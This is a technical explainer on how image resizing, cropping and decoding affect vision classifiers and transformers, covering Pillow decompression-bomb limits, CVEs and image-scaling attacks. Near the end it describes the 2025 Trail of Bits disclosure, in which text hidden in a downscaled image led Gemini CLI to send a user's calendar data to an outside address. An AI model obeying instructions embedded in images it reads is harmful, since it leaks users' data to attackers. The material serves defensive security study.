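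An object 200 pixels wide shrinks by a factor of 4,000 / 256 = 15.6, to about 13 pixels, which is narrower than one of the 16-pixel patches into which many vision transformers cut a picture. The object is hard to recognise after resizing because it fills a small share of the frame, not because the file has large dimensions. If the same photograph is saved at 600 by 400, the object is 20 pixels wide in the file and again about 13 pixels wide after resizing, although aliasing can make the two results differ slightly. Photographers can leave objects small in the frame when the camera records many pixels.

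Panoramas lose much more to the crop. A picture of 10,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes 2,560 by 256, and the crop keeps 224 of the 2,560 columns, or 8.75% of the width. An object 200 pixels wide would be 51 pixels wide after resizing, which is large enough to recognise, but the crop would include it only if it was in the middle 875 pixels of the original's width.

The pipeline for the newer ResNet-50 weights resizes to 232 instead of 256, so it keeps 62% of the 6,000 by 4,000 photograph but shrinks the object to 11.6 pixels. With a fixed tensor size, showing more of the picture always makes the objects in it smaller.

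Letterboxing keeps the whole image but sacrifices detail. It resizes the longer side to the target, keeps the proportions and fills the rest with a constant colour. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes centring the resized image on a black background to avoid losing information through cropping. At 224 pixels, the photograph becomes 224 by 149 and the object 7 pixels wide. The panorama becomes a band 22 pixels high, the object is about 4 pixels wide, and 90% of the tensor is black.

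Cutting the picture into tiles keeps both the edges and the detail. The photograph needs 27 × 18 = 486 tiles of 224 × 224 pixels, so the network must run 486 times. Qiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) point out in *UniViTAR* that tiles often cut the main object into pieces and lose the spatial relations between them. A tile that contains only a fin or some gravel may have no correct label.

### Apparent object size

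Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that the standard pipeline presents objects at different sizes in training and in use, even when the input tensor has the same dimensions. They call an object's size in the network's input its *apparent size*.

During training, the usual pipeline crops a random rectangle instead of the central square. The rectangle covers between about 8% and 100% of the photograph's area and is resized to 224 by 224, which magnifies the contents of small crops. Suppose a fish spans half the width of a square photograph. In use, the fish is 128 pixels long after the photograph is resized to 256 by 256. In training, it is 112 pixels long if the rectangle covers the whole photograph. If the rectangle's sides are half as long as the photograph's, the fish is 224 pixels long and can fill the frame.

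For a rectangle whose side is a fraction σ of the photograph's side, the ratio of the two sizes is

size in use / size in training = σ × (resized side in use / crop side in training)

For sizes of 256 and 224, the second factor is 256/224, or about 1.14. Since σ can be as low as 0.28, an object can appear about a third as large when the classifier is used as it did in training. Touvron and colleagues calculate that the ratio of the size in use to the size in training averages about 0.80.

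The mismatch matters because a convolutional network has no built-in tolerance for changes of scale. Its filters move across the picture, so they detect a pattern anywhere in it, but not the same pattern at twice the size. The network has to learn each size from examples.

If objects appear on average 0.80 times as large in testing as in training, enlarging the test picture by a factor of 1 / 0.80 = 1.25 should correct the average size. A network trained at 224 pixels would then be tested at 280. Touvron and colleagues enlarge the crop along with the picture, because otherwise less of the object would fit inside the crop.

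### Accuracy at different sizes

ResNet-50 accepts larger images because of its *global average pooling* layer. Its convolutional layers slide over an image of any size and produce 2,048 grids of numbers, each 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel input and 14 by 14 for a 448-pixel one. The pooling layer replaces each grid with its average, so the final layer receives 2,048 numbers either way. A network without this pooling layer, such as the original AlexNet, has separate weights for each grid position and fails on images of any size other than the one it was built for.

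The number of averages stays the same, but their values change, and the last layer's weights fit the values at the training size. If a feature produces 10 at one grid position and zero everywhere else, its average is 10 / 49 = 0.20 at 224 pixels, 10 / 196 = 0.05 at 448 pixels, and 10 / 4 = 2.5 at 64 pixels, where the grid is only 2 by 2. Touvron and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet photographs. Reducing the input from 224 to 64 pixels raised the share of averages that were exactly zero from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 from 1.2% to 11.9%. At 448 pixels, the values were less spread out than at 224.

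A larger test picture therefore corrects the object size and disturbs the averages. Touvron and colleagues trained separate copies of ResNet-50 at different sizes and tested each at several others. The figures are top-1 accuracies in per cent:

| Test size | Trained at 64 | Trained at 128 | Trained at 224 | Trained at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2 | 48.3 | 29.4 | 12.6 |
| 128 | 68.2 | 73.3 | 65.4 | 48.0 |
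| 224 | 55.3 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| 288 | 42.4 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 75.2 |
| 384 | 23.8 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 78.2 |
| 448 | 13.0 | 65.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| 480 | 9.7 | 63.9 | 75.9 | 78.7 |

The network trained at 224 pixels is most accurate at 288, close to the 280 that the object-size calculation predicts. At 448, twice the training size, its accuracy is only 0.4 points lower than at 224. Reducing the input to 128 lowers its accuracy by 11.6 points, so this network works far better on oversized images than on undersized ones.

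Networks tolerate larger images only up to a limit, which depends on the ratio of the image size to the training size. On 480-pixel images, the network trained at 224 pixels (a ratio of 2.1) loses about one point of accuracy. The network trained at 128 (a ratio of 3.75) loses 9 points compared with its accuracy at 128, and the accuracy of the network trained at 64 (a ratio of 7.5) falls to 9.7%.

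To check the explanation, Touvron and colleagues repeated the experiment with random crops of a fixed size, which do not magnify objects. The network trained at 224 pixels gained only 0.6 points when tested at 256, and its accuracy fell to 71.7% at 384, compared with 77.7% at that size in the main experiment. So the random magnification explains most of the gain from larger test pictures. The network also seems to learn from it to recognise objects at many sizes, which would explain why accuracy declines so much more slowly when training includes random magnification.

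Accuracy also changes irregularly between neighbouring sizes. When Touvron and colleagues increased the input one pixel at a time, accuracy dropped just after multiples of 32, where the final grid gains a row and a column. The drop just after 256 was large. Comparing 256 with 257 pixels would measure this effect rather than the effect of size, so it is better to use only multiples of 32.

### Fine-tuning at the new size

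As a remedy, Touvron and colleagues propose retraining only the final classification layer and the batch normalisation just before pooling, using images at the size planned for use. The retraining also uses the same resizing and central crop as normal use, so the classification layer learns from pooled averages like those it will later receive.

A ResNet-50 trained at 128 pixels and tested at 224 reached 75.7% accuracy without this step and 77.1% with it, slightly more than the 77.0% of a network trained at 224 throughout. For the network trained at 224 and tested at 384, the step raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.0%. Training at 384 from the start gave 78.2% and took 348.5 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 151.5 hours for training at 224 and then applying the step. The 79.8% in the paper's abstract is for a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels with CutMix, which pastes part of one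 training photograph into another, so that figure includes a benefit unrelated to image size.

Touvron and colleagues also tried to correct the averages without retraining. They fitted a formula to the distribution of the averages at each image size, then converted one distribution into the other. The fit was very close, but accuracy did not improve. One formula for all 2,048 averages cannot account for each feature changing in its own way. Retraining the classification layer does allow for these differences, and that step alone brought accuracy at 384 pixels to 78.9%, almost the full gain.

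Better networks gain less from this method. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing the Train-Test Resolution Discrepancy*, applied it to the EfficientNet family. The smallest network's accuracy rose from 77.6% at 224 pixels to 79.3% at 320, while that of a much larger one, already trained at 600 pixels, rose from 85.2% to 85.3%. They also changed the training labels slightly during fine-tuning, so these gains may not come from image size alone.

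### Patches, attention and position

The patches of a vision transformer have a fixed size, often 16 by 16 pixels, and each becomes one token, the list of numbers that represents it. In each layer, *attention* compares every token with every other and mixes their contents according to the result. A larger picture has more patches, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches:

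| Side of the picture | Patches | Pairs compared | Increase in pairs | Increase in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 14 × 14 = 196 | 38,416 | 1 | 1 |
| 448 | 28 × 28 = 784 | 614,656 | 16 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 437 | 21 |

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) note in *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition* that the computation a convolutional network needs is nearly proportional to the number of pixels. Enlarging an image from 224 to 1,024 pixels per side therefore requires about 21 times as much computation. In a transformer, the steps that treat each patch separately grow by the same factor, but the comparisons between patches grow 437-fold and come to account for most of the computation.

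Attention does not take into account where a patch came from, so many transformers add learned position numbers to each token. A network trained at 224 pixels has 196 lists of these numbers, one for each patch, and a 448-pixel picture needs 784. The software creates the extra lists by *position interpolation*, which treats the 14 by 14 grid as a small picture and enlarges it to 28 by 28. If one number in the list is 0.2 at one position and 0.6 at the next, linear interpolation puts 0.3 and 0.5 at the two new positions between them. In timm, a widely used library of image models, the user has to switch this on before a model will accept another size.

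Other transformers use *rotary positions*, which encode a patch's row and column by rotating the numbers that attention compares. A formula gives the angle for any row, so nothing needs enlarging. But a network trained on 14 rows has never processed the angles for the 40th row.

### How far transformers hold beyond their training size

The broadest recent test is by Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, who ran eleven public ImageNet transformers at up to 16 times their usual number of patches. These are six of them, all trained at 224 pixels with learned positions. The letters S, B and L stand for small, base and large:

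| Network | 224 | 320 | 448 | 640 | 896 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.9 | 79.6 | 75.8 | 64.0 | 41.2 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 82.0 | 79.8 | 74.3 | 63.3 |
| DeiT III-B | 83.8 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 67.0 |
| AugReg ViT-S | 81.4 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 70.7 | 54.5 |
| AugReg2 ViT-B | 85.1 | 85.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 53.4 |
| AugReg ViT-L | 85.8 | 86.0 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 74.6 |

At 320 pixels, accuracy is within 0.3 points of accuracy at the training size. The networks lose 1.3 to 4.1 points at 448 pixels and 11 to 39 points at 896. ResNet-50 loses only 0.4 points at 448, but its training also differed in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

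A network's accuracy at the training size poorly predicts how much accuracy it loses on larger images. AugReg2 ViT-B, for example, is the second most accurate network at 224 pixels and the second least accurate at 896. A base-sized network with one form of rotary position embedding still fell from 83.8% to 56.5% accuracy.

Bruce attributes part of the decline to *attention dilution*. A token's attention weights come from a softmax and add up to 1, so more patches mean less weight for each. If one important patch has a score of 5 and the other 195 have a score of 0, the important patch receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 195) = 43% of the weight. At 896 pixels there are 3,135 other patches, and the important patch's share falls to 4.5%.

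In a real enlargement, however, the object covers more patches too. If every patch had 16 identical copies, the copies of the important one would together keep their 43%. Bruce tested this by repeating each patch token inside seven of the networks, which lowered their scores by 0.8 to 6.1 points. Enlarging the pictures lowered the same networks' scores by 19 to 48 points, so most of the loss must have other causes. Apparent object size is a likely one, since an object is four times as wide at 896 pixels as at 224, and each patch shows a sixteenth as much of the picture.

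Bruce's remedy requires no training. It multiplies every attention score by

λ = ln N / ln N_train

where N is the number of tokens, including one extra token that collects the result for classification. For 896 pixels, λ = ln 3,137 / ln 197 = 1.52. The score of 5 becomes 7.6, and the important patch's share rises from 4.5% to 39%.

With this change, DeiT-S rose from 41.2% to 60.0% at 896 pixels, but AugReg ViT-L rose only from 74.6% to 75.2%. The median network recovered a third of the accuracy it had lost, and none returned to its accuracy at the training size. For a classifier that has not been fine-tuned, shrinking the image is still the better choice. Bruce does not explain why the multiplication helps beyond countering dilution.

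*Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) instead changes the network before training by adding a decay mask to attention. In tests of DeiT networks on images between 144 and 512 pixels, the version with the mask and no learned positions was slightly worse than the ordinary network at 224 pixels and better at higher resolutions. The tests did not include 896 pixels, where the largest losses occur.

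Most of the pictures in these tests were enlarged from smaller photographs. Only 4,257 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs have enough pixels to fill Bruce's 448-pixel input without enlargement, and only 448 have enough for 896. Enlarging the rest adds patches but no detail. The tables therefore show how a network handles a larger tensor, and they may understate how much accuracy it could gain from a sharp photograph of several megapixels. Bruce found that real detail does raise accuracy, but the set of 448 photographs is small.

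### Training at several sizes

A developer who expects pictures of different sizes can include them in training. Wang and colleagues trained one convolutional network on several sizes. It used the same weights for every size except in batch normalisation, where each size needed its own because the typical values inside the network change with image size. With ResNet-18 and the two sizes 224 and 96, accuracy rose by 1.6 points at 224 and fell by 0.8 at 96, compared with networks trained for one size each. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain at 224 to the small pictures, which reduce the average apparent object size in training, and the loss at 96 to the large ones, which increase the mismatch in object size between training and testing.

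Some photographs are easier to classify at a smaller size. One network trained at five sizes from 96 to 224 pixels classified 14.2% of the validation photographs correctly at 192 pixels but not at 96, and 3.8% correctly at 96 but not at 192. Combining predictions from several sizes can therefore help. Touvron and colleagues raised the accuracy of their fine-tuned ResNet-50 from 79.0% to 79.5% by averaging its scores at 384 and 352 pixels.

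Recent transformers drop the square crop. *SigLIP 2* (2025) presents image encoders trained with text, including a variant, NaFlex, that accepts images of different sizes and proportions. NaFlex resizes each image so that both sides are multiples of the patch size, changing the proportions as little as possible and keeping the number of patches below a chosen limit. It then interpolates the learned position embeddings to fit the resulting rectangular grid.

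With 16-pixel patches and a limit of 256 patches, the 6,000 by 4,000 photograph is shrunk to a grid of 19 by 13 patches, or 304 by 208 pixels. None of it is cropped, but the 200-pixel object is then only about 10 pixels wide. Raising the limit to 1,024 patches allows a grid of 39 by 26 and an object about 21 pixels wide, but requires about 17 times as many attention pairs. Under the 256-patch limit, the panorama fits uncropped into a grid of 50 by 5.

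Qiao and colleagues trained their UniViTAR networks partly at *native resolution*, where pictures keep their proportions and roughly their original size. Most of the training used 224-pixel squares because they need less computation. After 13 billion of these square samples, one billion samples at native resolution, each with between 64 and about 16,000 patches, were enough to adapt the network. It uses rotary positions and global average pooling, so neither its position encoding nor its pooling depends on a fixed number of patches.

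They then tested the 0.6-billion-parameter network at 12 input lengths from 256 to 16,384 patches. It classified ImageNet photographs by comparing them with written descriptions of the classes. Accuracy peaked between 1,024 and 4,096 patches. Because this network's patches are 14 pixels wide, the peak corresponds to squares 448 to 896 pixels wide, sizes at which Bruce's networks were already losing accuracy. The longest inputs correspond to squares 1,792 pixels wide. At every length, keeping the photographs' proportions gave better results than resizing and cropping them to a square.

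The decline occurred within the range of lengths used in training, so training a classifier on long inputs does not ensure that it performs equally well on all of them. Enlarging the images probably caused some of the decline, since few ImageNet photographs have enough detail for 16,384 patches.

The flattest results come from general-purpose encoders whose last layer was trained anew for each size. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports ImageNet accuracies for two such families, DINOv2 and DINOv3:

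| Approximate side in pixels | DINOv2-B | DINOv3-B | DINOv3-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 82.45 | 83.56 | 86.40 |
| 384 | 83.02 | 84.14 | 86.67 |
| 512 | 83.34 | 84.15 | 86.67 |
| 768 | 82.81 | 84.08 | 86.74 |

None of the encoders changes by more than one point over a threefold range of sizes. DINOv2's training included images of up to 518 pixels, so only the last row exceeds its training size. The images there are about 1.5 times larger, and the loss is half a point. The comparison with Bruce's networks is uneven because those networks kept a last layer fitted to a single size. Getting similar results from one of these encoders at 768 pixels would likewise require training a last layer at that size.

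## Very large files, memory limits and what shrinking changes

Accuracy at larger tensor sizes matters only if the computer can open the image, and file size is a poor guide to how much memory that takes.

### File size and decoded size

Image formats compress their contents, and some contents compress much better than others. PNG, a lossless format, replaces repeated data with short references to earlier copies. A plain white picture of 12,000 by 12,000 pixels is almost entirely repetition, so its PNG file takes only about 0.4 MB. A detailed photograph with the same dimensions can take several hundred times as much. After decoding, both occupy the same amount of memory, which depends only on the number of pixels and the bytes stored for each:

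| Form of the 12,000 by 12,000 picture | Bytes per pixel | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit grayscale | 1 | 144 MB |
| 8-bit colour | 3 | 432 MB |
| 8-bit colour inside Pillow | 4 | 576 MB |
| Colour as 32-bit numbers | 12 | 1,728 MB |
| After resizing to 224 by 224, as 32-bit numbers | 12 | 0.6 MB |

Pillow, a widely used Python imaging library, can hold at most half a billion colour pixels in a 2 GB segment of memory, according to the *Limits* page of its documentation. That works out at four bytes per pixel instead of three.

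Resizing the 8-bit picture before converting it to 32-bit numbers saves a lot of memory, because only the small copy is converted. A pipeline that converts first holds the full-sized 8-bit and 32-bit versions in memory together, which takes at least 2.16 GB. Four worker processes doing this at the same time need at least 8.6 GB, and normalisation may add another full-sized copy for each.

A limit on upload size doesn't prevent this. A service that accepts files of up to 10 MB will accept the white picture, and it may refuse a finely detailed photograph with a tenth as many pixels. It is safer to limit the dimensions, which software can read from the file's header before it decodes any pixels.

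### Pillow's two thresholds

A *decompression bomb* is a small file that expands to fill a computer's memory. Pillow's *Security* documentation page describes a check against such files. Pillow compares the number of pixels in a picture with a setting called `MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS`. It warns if the picture exceeds this limit and stops with an error if it exceeds twice the limit.

The default limit is 89,478,485 pixels, as a warning in *PIL*, a bug report about photo-album software, shows. At three bytes per pixel, that is a quarter of a gigabyte when a gigabyte means 1,024³ bytes. The error threshold is 178,956,970 pixels. Common sizes fall on either side:

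| Picture | Million pixels | Result with the default limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 × 3,000 | 12 | Opens |
| 10,000 × 9,000 | 90 | Warning |
| 12,000 × 12,000 | 144 | Warning |
| 15,000 × 15,000 | 225 | Error |
| 20,000 × 20,000 | 400 | Error |

The white picture therefore triggers only a warning, and Pillow goes on to decode all 144 million pixels. In the photo-album bug report, the program logged a warning for a picture of 135.7 million pixels, then carried on and logged another for one of 139.1 million. Pillow's documentation recommends treating the warning as an error and setting a memory limit for each worker process. It also recommends a lower maximum for dimensions, because a picture within the limit can still keep the processor busy during high-quality resizing.

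An error on an oversized image protects the computer but can interrupt the classification of other images. In *PIL Open image, causing DecompressionBombError*, a post on the fast.ai library's forum, a user was classifying images in batches with a ConvNeXt model when one picture of 191.7 million pixels made the whole batch fail. This had not happened in training because the user had already shrunk the training pictures. A pipeline that catches the error for each file can reject the oversized picture and still classify the others.

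Users who get the error often want to remove the check, which takes one line: `Image.MAX_IMAGE_PIXELS = None`. In February 2026, musaqlain, a contributor to the DeepForest library, reproduced the warning at 90 million pixels and the error at 225 million, then proposed adding this line to the library's start-up code. The setting applies to the whole Python process, so if a library changes it on start-up, the rest of the program loses the check too, including any part that opens files from strangers.

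Without the check, Pillow gives no warning or error based on the pixel count. It tries to decode even a 50,000 by 50,000 pixel image, which needs 10 GB at four bytes per pixel. If the memory runs out, the operating system may kill the program. Pillow's documentation advises against using `None` in production. A program for satellite images can instead raise the limit to a pixel count that the computer's memory can hold.

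The check can be tested with a small file by lowering the limit, as Pillow's own tests do in Debian's *test_decompression_bomb.py*. Their picture appears to have 128 × 128 = 16,384 pixels. It should trigger a warning when the limit is 16,383 and an error when the limit is 8,191, because it has more than twice that many pixels (16,382). It should trigger no warning when the limit is `None`.

### Data that the pixel limit does not cover

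A pixel limit doesn't restrict data that has no pixel count, such as the contents of a PDF. Until version 12.3.0, Pillow's PDF parser decompressed those contents without any limit. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59200* (2026) explains that the parser passed the length stated in the file to a decompression function, which uses that number only to decide how much memory to reserve at first and then reserves more as needed. A PDF of about 950 KB could fill 1 GB of memory, roughly the same ratio as for the white PNG, which uses the same compression method.

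Pillow's PDF flaw had existed since version 5.1.0, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-59200 Detail*, published on 14 July 2026 in the US government's vulnerability database. Pillow's *12.3.0*, the release notes for the corrected version, lists a default maximum for decompressed data, new size checks for font files and the little-used GD image format, and a fix for excessive memory use with JPEG 2000 pictures. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59200*, an attacker could use the PDF flaw to exhaust memory but not to run code or read data.

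A service that classifies only JPEG and PNG photographs has no reason to parse PDFs, but it may open other formats unintentionally, because Pillow recognises a format by the file's first bytes, not its name. A file called `goldfish.jpg` can therefore contain a different format. Tenable's *CVE-2026-40192* describes another decompression bomb, in the astronomy format FITS, which affected Pillow versions 10.3.0 to 12.1.1. Users who could not upgrade could work around it by telling Pillow which formats to accept and leaving out FITS. Restricting formats this way is sensible for any classifier that needs only two or three.

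Advisories from 2026 describe similar mistakes in servers that run vision-language models for many users, though they concern unlimited downloads and unlimited numbers of pictures more than the dimensions of one picture. NVD's *CVE-2026-0599 Detail* covers version 3.3.6 of text-generation-inference, a server from Hugging Face. The server looked for image links in a user's text, downloaded each linked file in full and copied it in memory before decoding, even for requests that it later rejected as too long. Tenable's *CVE-2026-0599* adds that the default installation had neither a memory limit nor a login, so an outsider could crash the whole machine.

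vLLM, another such server, reads 32 frames from a video by default. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026) reports that one way of submitting a video bypassed this limit, so a single request could contain thousands of JPEG frames, which the server decoded until it ran out of memory. Version 0.19.0 corrected this. In Corgea's *vLLM*, the fault concerns sound, but the mistake is the same as limiting an image's file size. The server restricted audio uploads to 25 MB without restricting the decoded sound, and a 25 MB file expanded to about 14.9 GB.

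Very small images need a limit too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-143* (2026) describes how a 1×1 pixel image could stop vLLM completely when it ran one family of models. The image caused a mismatch in tensor dimensions that the program did not handle. A test set for large images should also include tiny ones, since the same dimension check can reject both.

### What shrinking does to stripes

A picture that fits in memory still has to shrink before it reaches most classifiers, and the result depends on how the software chooses the new pixels. Consider a row of alternating black and white pixels, with values 0, 255, 0, 255 and so on. To halve its width, the software can keep every second pixel or average each pair. To reduce it to a third, it can keep every third pixel or average each group of three:

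| Method | Half the width | A third of the width |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one pixel per group | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 255, 0, 255 |
| Average each group | 128, 128, 128, 128 | 85, 170, 85, 170 |

If software halves the width of an image of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, by keeping every second pixel, the result is completely black or completely white, depending on which pixel it starts with. The network then receives a blank image. Averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels also removes the stripes, but the resulting grey preserves the average brightness. No method can keep these stripes at half the width, because each black and white pair has to fit into a single pixel.

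When an image is shrunk to a third of its width, keeping one pixel per group produces stripes again, but they correspond to stripes three times as wide as the real ones. This false pattern is called *aliasing*. It appears because a regular pattern needs at least two samples per repetition to be shown correctly. Averaging each group reduces the false stripes to a third of their contrast but doesn't remove them, because a plain average is an imperfect filter.

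Ordinary files can contain such patterns. A black-and-white scan often represents grey as a mixture of black and white dots, and if the software keeps only the black ones, the grey area turns black. A tester can check for this by running a picture of one-pixel stripes through the pipeline and inspecting the tensor. If the tensor is solid black or white, the resizing step reads some pixels and ignores those between them. A check for blank images that runs only on the original file would miss this case, because the original still has variation.

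### Image-scaling attacks

If the resizing step uses only a few pixels, those pixels determine what the network receives, and the rest of the picture can show a person something else. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) presents this as an attack and reports misclassifications on image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though the details of their resizing were hidden.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to aliasing. They describe each resizing method by its *kernel width* σ, the number of neighbouring source pixels it combines along each side to make one new pixel. The *scaling ratio* β is the old side divided by the new one. For a square picture, the share r of pixels that affect the result is at most

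r ≤ σ² / β²

Shrinking the 12,000-pixel picture to 224 gives a ratio of 53.6. Bilinear resizing with a kernel width of 2 then uses at most 2² / 53.6² = 0.14% of the pixels. The rest could change completely without affecting the tensor.

Quiring and colleagues compared three libraries in the versions of that time. For this picture, their formulas give the following widths in source pixels:

| Method | OpenCV and TensorFlow | Pillow |
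|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 107 |
| Bicubic | 4 | 214 |
| Area | 54 | 54 |

OpenCV and TensorFlow kept the bilinear and bicubic filter widths fixed however much the picture shrank. Pillow widened the filters in proportion, so every source pixel had some influence. Two pipelines that both specify "bilinear" can therefore differ greatly in how much of the source image they use. *Area scaling* averages all the pixels in each block with equal weight, as in the lower row of the stripes table.

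To measure the danger, Quiring and colleagues manipulated 600 ImageNet photographs, using scaling ratios between 2 and 10. An attack counted as successful only if the network VGG19 recognised the hidden picture after shrinking and a person looking at the full-sized picture noticed nothing. VGG19 recognised the hidden picture in nearly all cases with every standard method except Pillow's bilinear resizing, where it did so in 87% of cases. When 36 people examined a sample, they missed most of the manipulations aimed at OpenCV and TensorFlow once the ratio exceeded 5, but they always spotted the hidden picture with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods.

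### Area scaling and the median filter

Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling where averaging pixels equally does not harm later steps. They also tested it against an attacker who knew the system used it. In every case, the attacker could still make the small picture that the network receives look as intended, but only by changing the large picture so much that a person looking at it could see the hidden content.

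This protection matters when a person and a network are supposed to judge the same picture, for example when someone approves photographs for a training set. In a fully automatic system nobody looks at the original, so an attacker who wants the label "dog" can simply submit a photograph of a dog.

Area scaling also leaves traces of the manipulation in the small picture, and these can produce a wrong label. Quiring and colleagues therefore proposed a filter that runs before resizing. It finds the pixels that the resizing method will read and replaces each with the median of its neighbours, excluding any neighbours that the method will also read. If eight of nine pixels have the value 200 and one manipulated pixel has the value 10, their median is 200, while their average is about 179 because the manipulated pixel still darkens it.

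In their tests, the median filter prevented all the attacks that had worked before. It restored the label of the original photograph in at least 99.6% of cases and left the label of unaltered photographs unchanged in at least 98.9%. A faster filter that picks a random neighbour restored between 88% and 98%. An attacker who knew about the median filter had to change so many pixels that the manipulation was easy to see. The median filter took much less time than running VGG19, but its running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio, so it is poorly suited to the 12,000-pixel picture.

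Researchers did not seem very worried about these attacks in 2020. TU Braunschweig (2020) quoted Konrad Rieck, Quiring's colleague there, as saying in August that nobody had reported a real attack. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes the attacks as easy to detect and defeat, and notes that only some popular preprocessing methods were vulnerable by default. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) reliably detected manipulation of the entire scaled picture, even when the attacker adapted to the detector, and reported strong results when only small parts were manipulated.

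A safe resizing step does not make the network safe. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) points out that attackers can target both the scaling algorithm and the model. An adversarial example that already matches the network's input size can fool the network without being resized.

### The 2025 disclosure

The attacks became more serious once models could follow written instructions. A hidden picture makes an ImageNet classifier return a wrong label, but a vision-language model may follow instructions in hidden text. This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which an instruction reaches a model through material it was only supposed to read.

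In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated this on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line program, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. A user uploaded a picture that looked harmless, but the shrunken copy contained instructions. The model followed them and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to another person's email address. This worked because the program's connection to Zapier, a service that links applications, was set to approve every action without asking the user.

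Trail of Bits also demonstrated image-scaling attacks on these products:

- Vertex AI Studio, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through another command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark

The person sees a different picture from the one the model receives because the interface displays the original, perhaps resized for the screen, while the server shrinks the upload to a different size with a different method. Vertex AI Studio showed the high-resolution picture, and Gemini CLI showed no preview. Image-loading errors can also cause a mismatch. GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) reports that vLLM ignored the rotation stored in some photographs and mishandled transparency in some PNG files, which could make nearly invisible overlays visible to the model.

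Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads and not shrinking them. If shrinking is necessary, it recommends showing the user the image that the model will receive, including in command-line programs. The firm considers the strongest protection to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This works however the text got into the image, whereas the other two measures only address changes during preprocessing.

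A classifier with a 224-pixel input has to shrink larger images, but limiting upload dimensions still helps. If uploads are at most 1,000 pixels per side, the scaling ratio stays below 4.5. A fixed-width resizing method ignores far fewer pixels at that ratio than at 53.6, although some manipulations may still be hard to see.

Trail of Bits does not consider choosing the least vulnerable resizing method a robust defence, although Quiring and colleagues had recommended one such method, area scaling. The firm's examples concern nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing, and it gives no measurements for area scaling that would settle the disagreement. Neither its account nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a response from Google or Genspark. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025),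 the summary of a later talk, again proposes showing users the processed picture and restricting what a model can do, but mentions no fixes by the companies.

### Hidden text that survives averaging

Averaging can fail even to conceal hidden content from the model when that content does not depend on aliasing. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, tested defences on 100 pictures with hidden text. They counted a success for the attacker if Qwen2.5-VL-7B did not report the text at 512 pixels per side but did report it after the picture had shrunk to 64:

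| Treatment before the model | Attacker's success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68 |
| Area scaling | 67 |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 pixels | 67 |
| JPEG compression and area scaling | 69 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 67 |
| Random masking | 68 |

None of the treatments made a measurable difference. The text in these pictures consists of broad differences between light and dark, which averaging is designed to preserve. Quiring and colleagues studied content that depends on a few isolated pixels, so the two results do not conflict. The median filter here also differs from the one from 2020, which would use a 16-by-16-pixel window for this amount of shrinking.

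The danger depends strongly on how much the picture shrinks. In a separate test on four commercial models, Zhao and colleagues measured an average success rate of 58.8% at 64 pixels, 17.7% at 128 and 6.9% at 224. All the originals were 512 pixels wide, so the figures do not show what happens when a much larger picture shrinks to 224.

The defence that helped, ScaleGuard, compares the 512-pixel picture with nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the picture if text appears consistently in the small copies but not in the large one. On 70 new pictures, it lowered the attacker's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. After the attacker had one round to adapt to the detector, ScaleGuard lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15.0% on 40 other pictures. Under a stricter rule for deciding whether the model had recovered the text, the rates for the 70 pictures were 15.7%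 without the defence and 5.7% with it.

ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 harmless pictures, but with a sample that small, its true rejection rate for harmless pictures could still be about 4%. ScaleGuard also has to read ten versions of every picture, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure how long this takes.

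## Preprocessing that differs between training and use

Developers often train a classifier with one set of software and run it with another, for example on a phone. Differences in how the two resize images can turn the same file into different tensors, so even without an attack, the network may receive an ordinary photograph in a form it was not trained on.

### How one file becomes several tensors

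The differences can start at decoding, because the JPEG standard does not require every decoder to produce identical pixels. Li and colleagues found slightly different colour constants in Pillow and OpenCV. Pillow computes red as Y + 1.402 × (Cr − 128), while OpenCV uses 1.403. If Y is 100 and Cr is 174, the results are 164.49 and 164.54, which round to 164 and 165. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* that some libraries also use a faster, less exact calculation to rebuild blocks of pixels from the wave patterns that JPEG stores.

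One decoder may also fail to open a file that another can. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026), a speed comparison, left out 276 WhatsApp pictures because not every decoder accepted them.

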